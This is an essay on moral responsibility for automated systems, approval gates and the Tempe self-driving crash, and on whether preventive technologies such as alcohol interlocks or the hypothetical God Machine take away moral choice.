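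Both arguments are weakest where they move from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody is responsible for it". Matthias dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But the people who deploy a machine can still learn from statistics what to expect. Managers who have tested their approvers can't know which dangerous requests will get through, but if they know roughly how many will and carry on, they have accepted those misses.

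Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that miss their target. He thinks it fails for a weapon with goals of its own, but that is a strong assumption to make about a pump controller or a coding agent. Most current agents don't retrain themselves while in use, although their behaviour can still be hard to predict. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a failure is so new that nobody could have roughly estimated its probability.

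Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This would give victims somebody to hold to account, and a general who had accepted responsibility might be more reluctant to deploy the robot. But accepting responsibility can't make someone guilty of an act they couldn't have prevented, so the proposal is better at settling who must answer for the harm, pay compensation or resign than who deserves blame.

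### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. According to the summary of his argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap; if we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame.

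The second half of this seems too hasty. It works for an avalanche, but a company chooses to install an agent and can also choose to organise the work so that nobody can be traced. The injured cyclist can reasonably object to that choice, and is also owed an explanation and some assurance that the harm won't happen again, even if nobody deserves blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates these demands by distinguishing four gaps, each of which could occur at the water plant.

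| Gap | What is missing | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Several people each made a small, excusable mistake |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | The operator can't tell the cyclist why the agent wanted 4.5 bar |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The plant belongs to the city, but a contractor keeps the software secret |
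| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers rely on the operator to catch errors, and the operator assumes the engineers have tested everything |

None of these gaps requires a machine that learns. Large organisations had what philosophers call the problem of many hands long before AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it did. A gate can create the last gap by itself, because each side may rely on the other and take less care.

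Fixing one gap may leave the others open. An insurer can pay the cyclist without anyone explaining what happened or repairing the rule. Software that can explain the agent's proposal a week later helps with accountability, but the explanation comes too late to help the operator at 14:06.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would treat robots the same way, as long as the failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for bridges, while nobody yet knows what it means for AI. They also worry that leaving the standard to technical experts would let them excuse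 themselves.

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. People who make these choices suffer for it, and others may blame them whatever they choose. A machine doesn't suffer, so handing it the choice could spare people this burden, but only if nobody then insists on holding a person responsible for the result.

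The main objection is that whoever hands over the choice remains responsible for the result. If hospital managers would answer for a budget they drew up themselves, it is hard to see why letting a machine draw it up should excuse them. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful, as when two farmers let an arbitrator divide their land. His reply is convincing if the managers chose a reliable system and checked how it makes the trade-offs, both of which Danaher requires.

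His argument applies to few gated machines, though. Approving a command that bursts a pipe is an ordinary mistake that a better process could have prevented. The argument would apply if the plant had to cut off water to one of two districts in a drought. With an approval prompt, one operator would then bear the whole burden of a tragic choice, when the city could have agreed on a rule beforehand.

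### Meaningful human control and the "approve" button

In the 2010s, many campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such weapons might lack. The phrase was attractive partly because it was vague enough for people with different views to accept. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, with two conditions called tracking and tracing.

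Tracking requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and can't do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and can fulfil that role.

One way to test tracking is to change a reason and see whether the result changes. A weak pipe gives the operator a good reason to refuse 4.5 bar. If the screen doesn't show the pipe's age, the operator will approve the request whether the pipe is weak or sound, so the system doesn't track that reason. The system also fails the test if the operator refuses and the agent resubmits the request until a tired colleague accepts it.

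An operator does not meet the tracing condition if they have had only an hour's training, don't know that the forecasts are unreliable in hot weather, and think of the button as a formality. Someone else may still meet it, such as an engineer who understands the forecasts and accepts responsibility for the rules.

A click on "approve" is therefore not enough for meaningful human control, and it isn't always necessary. The plant's pressure switch responds to the danger of a burst more reliably than a distracted person does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly accept that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane could remain under meaningful human control without anyone supervising it.

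The conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The plant's owner may want cheap water, the operator a quiet shift and the residents sound pipes. A system could track the owner's reasons perfectly and still be dangerous, so somebody has to decide whose reasons should count. Both conditions are also matters of degree, and there is no accepted way to measure when a system has met them.

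### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The person is usually the one nearest the machine when it fails, such as a pilot who has to take over seconds after the autopilot switches off.

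On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was behind the wheel and was supposed to intervene if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. In that time the car travelled over 100 metres, roughly twice the distance an alert driver would need to stop, although a person might not have seen her as early in the dark. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Its design didn't allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it finally detected the danger, it waited a second before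 acting, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The company told investigators that this was to prevent erratic driving and that it relied on the operator to intervene. A few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It forbade operators to use their phones but rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

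Vasquez looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The board named her failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed where she did while impaired by drugs and that Arizona oversaw testing inadequately.

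In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. Her lawyers said that a television programme was playing on her own phone but that she had been looking at work messages on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

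Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job, but she wasn't doing it. However, boredom makes it hard for anyone to watch a machine that nearly always works, and Uber removed safeguards that might have compensated, namely the second person, the Volvo's braking and any early warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Uber meant to test unfinished technology on public roads and that Arizona had invited such tests to attract technology companies. They attribute some of the blame to both because the car was also responding to Uber's and Arizona's reasons.

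It was fair to blame Vasquez, but unfair to blame only her. Danaher warns that when new technology leaves it unclear who is responsible, rushing to hold someone responsible can produce scapegoats. It can also leave the danger in place, because replacing the operator wouldn't have changed the software.

### Four questions to ask about each person

A practical way to avoid holding only the nearest person responsible is to list everyone who shaped the outcome and ask what each of them knew, what they could change, how long they had to act, and what they were paid to do. The list should include the designers, the deployers who put the machine to use, the authorisers who permitted that use, and the person who approved or supervised the action. For Tempe, the answers might look like this.

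| | Knew | Could change | Had | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's designers | How the software delayed braking | The software and its warnings | Months | Make the car drive itself |
| Uber's managers | That one person was watching alone | Crew size, video checks, the Volvo's braking | Months | Run the tests and make progress |
| Arizona officials | That companies were testing on public roads | The conditions for testing | Years | Protect road users and attract business |
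| The operator | That the car was experimental | The brakes and steering | Seconds | Watch the road |

Each person's responsibility should be judged by the situation when they acted, because a danger often looks obvious only afterwards. What they should have found out also counts, since otherwise a manager could avoid blame by never asking. It also helps to ask whether acting differently would probably have prevented the harm. Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. If two managers ignored the same warning, that doesn't halve the blame of either.

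Pay matters because it shows what an organisation wanted from its reviewers. A company that pays them for each request they clear is asking for speed, even if it trains them to be careful. The manager who set the pay is therefore partly responsible, though this doesn't excuse a reviewer who sees an obvious danger and approves the request anyway.

Suppose the operator at the water plant had nine seconds to decide, had a queue to clear and couldn't see the pipe's age. The engineer who left the age off the screen had months to add it and knew that the operator would depend on the screen. Most of the blame belongs to the engineer, or to the manager who refused the engineer the time to do it properly. If the screen had instead shown "pipe rated to 4.2 bar" and the operator had had ten minutes to decide, most of the blame would belong to the operator.

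Testing the approval process also affects who is responsible. Managers might honestly believe that approval works until they have measured it, but afterwards they can no longer treat a missed hazard as the approver's failure alone.

Answering the four questions for everyone still leaves separate decisions about who should explain the accident, who should pay and who should repair the system. The best person to repair the screen may be an engineer who had nothing to do with the accident.

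### What an approval record proves

Suppose the plant's log shows that at 14:06 an operator's security key signed the command "set pump 4 to 4.5 bar until 18:00". If the system is secure, this is strong evidence that someone with that key approved exactly that command at that time. It also makes it hard for the key's owner to claim the agent acted without asking.

The log doesn't prove that the key's owner was the person using it, or that this person read the request, understood it and could have refused without getting into trouble. Nor is it evidence that 4.5 bar was safe. A company that presents the signature as proof that the operator made an informed decision is using it to create a moral crumple zone.

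A fuller record can protect the operator. An exact copy of the screen can show investigators that the pipe's age was missing. Decision times may show that the operator had answered 150 requests that day at nine seconds each, a pace managers could also have seen. The record should therefore also identify the people who shaped the approval, including those who wrote the rule, chose what the screen showed and set the staffing level, and it should include the warnings they received.

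The company usually holds all this evidence, and an injured person or a dismissed operator may struggle to get it. If an outside body kept a copy, it would be harder for the company to release only the line with the operator's name.

### What the law requires

Criminal liability mostly depends on personal fault, which helps explain why Vasquez was prosecuted. Civil law provides more ways to hold a company liable. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so the cyclist would probably sue the water company, not the operator. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

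The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this last rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones remain under the 1985 rules. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

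Several of its rules are directly relevant to gates. A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product was defective, so a manufacturer can't simply reply that the machine changed after the sale. A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, and Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, might be such a rule. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. An operator's careless approval would therefore not protect the maker of a defective agent from the cyclist's claim, although the maker might recover some of the money from the water company.

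The Directive has large exceptions. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury and damage to property or data, but not for damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. A company whose agent deleted its customer database would have to rely on its contract or on national law. Manufacturers can also usually avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, so victims of a new kind of failure may go uncompensated. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

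In the United States, these claims depend mainly on each state's law of negligence and product liability. Britain has dealt with the nearest-human problem more directly for cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself. The company behind the system is responsible instead. The protection wouldn't have helped someone in Vasquez's position, because it covers only cars that the government has authorised as safe to drive themselves, and a test car still needs a driver who watches the road.

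## Whether preventing wrongdoing takes away moral choice

If a device stops a car from starting when the driver is drunk, nobody can blame that driver for driving drunk. It is less clear whether a sober driver of the same car still deserves credit for staying sober, or whether the device has taken that choice away.

### Persuading, deterring and preventing

People who want to stop a wrongful act can persuade others not to commit it, deter them with penalties, or make it impossible. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword illustrates all three in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) with an imaginary golf club. At first the club trusts its members to keep their motorised carts off the greens, and they do so out of consideration for each other. When newer members are less careful, the club introduces fines and cameras. Eventually it gets carts that stop automatically before reaching a green.

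*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) describes this last step as a change from telling people they "shouldn't" do something to arranging things so that they "can't". A car that brakes by itself at red lights prevents the offence, whereas even a camera that catches everyone who runs a red light only deters it, because a driver can still run the light and pay the fine.

Rich, an American law professor, is mainly concerned with prevention that a government imposes on everyone. When a court orders an interlock for a convicted driver, the conviction justifies the restriction. A device in every new car needs a different justification, because it also restricts people whom nobody has accused of anything.

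Few access controls prevent an act completely. A breath-alcohol interlock mostly deters a driver who could borrow another car or get a sober friend to blow into the device, because it makes drink-driving more trouble.

### Morality delegated to devices

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Latour (1992) describes getting into his car in a bad mood and deciding not to wear his seat belt. An alarm sounds, and after twenty seconds he gives in. He then imagines a contest in which engineers connect the belt to the ignition, a driver has a mechanic disconnect it, and the engineers respond with a belt that closes around the driver when the door shuts. "I cannot be bad anymore," Latour writes. He asks whether the morality is in the driver or in the device, and concludes that the driver, the car, the engineers and the police produce the good behaviour together.

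Latour calls handing over a task in this way "delegation". His main example is a door that visitors leave open in winter. The owners could train every visitor, hire a porter or fit a spring. A porter needs constant supervision, while a spring is fitted once and then needs some maintenance. But a strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to pass through quickly, and those who don't know this get hit in the face. Latour calls the behaviour that a device requires of its users "prescription", and regards it as the moral side of machines.

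An alcohol interlock similarly takes over the job of a friend who would have taken away the driver's keys. It also requires a long, steady breath, which a sober person with weak lungs may not be able to give. Latour's account is useful here because it draws attention to the engineers, who decided what the device would require and therefore who would have difficulty using it.

Latour points out that a watching policeman would see the same result whether the driver chose to wear the seat belt or the car forced it. That result is enough for road safety, but it is less helpful for judging the driver. A burglar in a locked cell also commits no burglaries, and nobody would call him honest for that reason.

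The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed Latour's idea in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). He argues that devices shape how people see a situation as well as what they do in it. An ultrasound scan, for example, can show expectant parents that their child may be born with a serious condition. They then face a decision that earlier parents did not have, and refusing the scan is also a decision. Verbeek concludes that freedom means being able to recognise technology's influence and respond to it, rather than being free of it. Since designers influence people anyway, he thinks they should do it deliberately and openly.

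On this view, some devices give people more moral choice. Many drivers don't know whether they are over the alcohol limit. A dashboard that displayed the reading but allowed the car to start would let them make an informed decision, though it wouldn't stop a drunk person who was determined to drive. An interlock that blocked the car without explanation would give the driver little information to act on.

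### Doing right for the right reasons

The automatic carts at Brownsword's golf club protect the greens better than trust did, but he worries that members no longer show consideration by keeping off the grass. He thinks a moral community needs more than good behaviour, because its members have to try to do what is right because it is right, and expect the same of each other.

Persuasion appeals directly to moral reasons. Deterrence adds a selfish reason but leaves the moral one available, since an honest golf club member can keep off the greens without thinking about the fine. Prevention makes the wrongful act impossible, so the member can no longer choose to refrain from it. Brownsword accepts some technological control, particularly where it protects conditions that any community depends on. He is more concerned about the combined effect if governments and companies come to rely on it everywhere.

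This is partly a prediction about psychology, and the evidence for it is limited. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the lateness continued after the fines ended. Apparently parents had begun to see lateness as something they could pay for, rather than as a failure to meet an obligation. But a locked door doesn't offer the choice to pay, and it may not have the same effect, since most people still think burglary is wrong after centuries of locking their houses.

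A gate on one very dangerous act probably does little harm to a moral community. Gates on hundreds of small acts, such as littering or jumping a queue, could do more harm, because people get most of their practice at being considerate from small choices like these.

### The God Machine

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined an extreme form of prevention in *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012). In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe the machine as an imaginary computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think interference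 with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

They want to find out whether there is a good reason for the horror most people feel at the idea of this machine. They don't expect anyone to build it.

John Harris, a British philosopher, argues that a machine that prevented wrongdoing would take away the "freedom to fall". The phrase is based on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand "though free to fall". In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) argues that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, and someone who does no evil hasn't necessarily made that choice.

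He also argues that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never travel. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. Even if she dies naturally without finding out, she has lost the control she thought she had over her death.

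These examples show that an unused freedom can matter, but they all concern things that people are arguably entitled to do. An unused passport is valuable because travelling is a legitimate choice. The value of an unused ability to torture a child is much harder to identify. Harris could reply that the value lies in choosing not to torture, so it matters whether people can still make that choice when torture is blocked.

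Robert Sparrow makes a political objection to the God Machine in *Better living through chemistry*. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone else has power over them, even if that person never uses it. For example, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes. Sparrow argues that the God Machine could make people unfree in this way even if it intervened only against immoral choices.

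Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would make permanent lists of some forbidden and some allowed acts, and the machine would stop assembly members from deciding to change them. That would protect people from a murderous majority, but nobody could correct a mistake in the lists. Whoever sets the limit on a car's alcohol sensor has far less power, provided they can't also stop the car for other reasons.

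### Frankfurt's cases

Many philosophers have assumed that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this with roughly the following case. Black wants Jones to do something and can control Jones's decisions, but he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because Black played no part in what happened.

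Persson and Savulescu apply this reasoning to good acts. They imagine a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. They argue that if you decide rightly without its help, you deserve as much praise as anyone else, because your reasons were the same.

They similarly say that a man who decides to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely. Harris cites John Locke, who held in the seventeenth century that such a man stays voluntarily but isn't free to leave. Both descriptions can be true, because the man's reason for staying, which matters for praise and blame, is separate from the options he had. The God Machine could therefore reduce a good person's freedom without reducing their moral credit.

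Critics of Frankfurt's argument ask how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If some earlier sign guaranteed the decision, Jones's choice was already settled, and people who think responsibility requires real alternatives would deny that he was responsible. If nothing guaranteed it, Black would have to wait until Jones began to decide, and by then Jones would have had at least a small alternative.

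The case for a gate on a machine doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because an interlock, unlike the God Machine, doesn't change anyone's decisions. A drunk man can still decide to drive, walk to his car and try to start it. He is free to choose wrongly, and the interlock only stops him from carrying out his choice. Harris's objection therefore has much less force against an interlock than against the God Machine.

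### Three drivers

Suppose every new car has a sensor that checks the driver for alcohol. Ann never drives after drinking. Ben tries to drive drunk, and the sensor stops him. Carla is sober, but the sensor stops her by mistake. Each of them could lose freedom, moral credit, practice in making judgements, or the respect of being trusted.

| | Freedom | Moral credit | Practice | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
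| Ann | Loses an option she would never use | Keeps it | May lose some | Slight |
| Ben | Can't commit the offence in this car | Gets none for not driving | Loses a chance to stop himself | Slight, because the sensor was right |
| Carla | Loses a trip she was entitled to make | Keeps it, though others may doubt her | Loses little | Serious |

Ann deserves as much credit as she did before, since she stays sober or takes a taxi for the same reasons. Knowing that she deserves it is a separate matter. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* points out that people living under the God Machine seemingly couldn't justify praising themselves or others for not committing terrible acts. Under the machine, Ann would never know whether she had refrained or it had changed her mind. The car sensor doesn't create this doubt, because she can remember deciding to take the taxi.

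Ben deserves no credit for staying off the road, and normally we would blame him for trying to drive. Rich shows why it becomes harder to blame someone for trying once everybody knows about the sensor. Someone who has had two glasses of wine and would once have taken a taxi to be safe can now try the car and rely on the sensor to stop them if they are over the limit. Either a careful person or a reckless one could therefore make the same attempt. But if Ben can barely stand, he can't claim he was unsure whether he was over the limit.

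Relying on the sensor in this way could also weaken people's judgement. Suppose 1,000 people go over the limit one evening, and 100 of them would drive if their cars had no sensor. If all 1,000 instead try to start their cars because they trust the sensor to stop them, one that detects 99% of drunk drivers will let ten drive. One that detects 90% will let 100 drive, as many as would have driven without it. People who have stopped counting their drinks may also be more dangerous when they borrow an older car that has no sensor.

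The re-arrest figures for convicted drivers are mildly reassuring, because these drivers don't seem to have become worse after the interlock was removed. But they had already shown poor judgement, so the result may not apply to Ann.

Rich adds that society teaches people what is wrong partly by punishing it in public. A device that prevented nearly every offence would leave few trials to learn from. He thinks this is a limited problem for drunk driving, because some offenders would still get past the sensor and the courts would still punish other kinds of reckless driving.

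In the newspaper column *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich also says that hidden prevention "treats us like children", because making moral decisions is part of being an adult. He concludes that the sensor should operate openly, so that people at least know what society considers wrong. Ann may still resent having to pass a test each time she drives, but she would have more reason to feel insulted if only people of her age or neighbourhood had to take it, rather than everyone.

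Carla has the strongest complaint. The car has treated her as an offender, her passengers may believe she is one, and she may miss work. Rich expects American courts wouldn't require a hearing before the car refuses to start, since a hearing would defeat the purpose. He thinks she may be owed a remedy afterwards, and that the sensor should keep a record she can use as evidence. He would also set the cut-off slightly below the legal limit, so that more of the errors near the limit fall on people who have been drinking. This wouldn't help Carla if her sensor had broken.

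### When breaking the rule is right

A gate also blocks the rare act that breaks a rule but is right. Rich gives the example of a husband who is over the alcohol limit when his wife goes into labour and nobody else can drive her to hospital. A court might excuse him for driving if the danger to her and the baby was greater than the danger he created on the road, but that doesn't help them if the car won't start. If one in 100,000 of the roughly 125 million drunk trips that Americans make each year were justified, a device without exceptions would block about 1,250 justified trips a year. Some of these drivers could call an ambulance or a neighbour instead, but others would have no alternative.

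Rich is cautious about the obvious remedy, an emergency override, because drunk people are bad at judging whether they are in an emergency. He also suggests that a device without exceptions might persuade the husband not to drink when the baby is due.

The God Machine would face a harder version of this problem, because killing is sometimes justified, as in self-defence. Persson and Savulescu would permanently forbid only the killing and torture of innocent people who haven't consented. Harris doubts that even a superhuman machine could reliably make the necessary distinctions. An alcohol sensor can't make them at all, because it detects only alcohol, not the driver's reason for needing the car.

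Some people break a law to change it. Mildred and Richard Loving brought down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967 by challenging their convictions under it. Civil-rights protesters held sit-ins that the authorities treated as trespass. If a machine had made these offences impossible, the Lovings would have had no convictions to challenge and the protesters could not have protested this way.

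Prevention doesn't always rule out a legal challenge. Same-sex couples in the United States sued after officials refused to give them marriage licences, so a refusal, like a conviction, can give people something to challenge in court. But people can only challenge a refusal they know about. Rich warns that when technology removes an option, people may not notice that it has gone or realise that the government removed it. A government that used something like the God Machine to prevent political crimes would leave nobody to object, because the people it stopped wouldn't remember wanting to break the law.

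### What potential victims are owed

The user bears all these losses, but the people a machine could injure have more at stake. Persson and Savulescu argue that any good in being free to commit an atrocity is tiny compared with the harm to the victim. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents tormenting their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

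The same reasoning applies to Ben. The chance to resist driving drunk might be good for his character, but he has many other chances to resist temptation, and a cyclist he hits may lose her only life. She also never agreed to take that risk for his moral development. For harm this serious, her claim to protection seems clearly stronger than his claim to that chance, provided the sensor works well enough to protect her.

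Harris can still object that making the world safer doesn't make people better. Persson and Savulescu largely accept this. They don't count the God Machine as moral enhancement because it prevents terrible acts without strengthening anyone's motivation to do right. We should likewise judge an interlock as protection for other road users, and its failure to make Ben a better person is not a reason to remove it.

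The victims' claim doesn't justify preventing every crime. Rich thinks people have good grounds to object when the conduct isn't serious enough to deserve punishment, when the law only protects people from themselves, or when a gate would interfere with constitutional rights such as free speech. These objections mostly don't apply to drunk driving, although he expects some public sympathy for drivers who are barely over the limit.

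Drunk driving is also unusually easy to define, because a driver over the limit is guilty whatever they intended or believed, which lawyers call strict liability. According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich considers prevention permissible for crimes of this kind. He thinks preventing most other crimes would threaten people's freedom to think what they like, including about committing crimes.

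The cyclist's claim is weaker against Carla, who posed no danger to her. It can justify asking Carla to accept a small risk of delay for everyone's safety, as we ask of airline passengers at security, but not leaving her stranded with no way to correct the mistake.

It also has less force for Latour's seat belt, because the person most at risk is the driver who refuses to wear it. An unbelted driver can injure other people in the car and add to public medical costs, but these harms are smaller than those of drunk driving. For seat belts, an alarm that leaves the driver a choice is easier to defend than an ignition lock.
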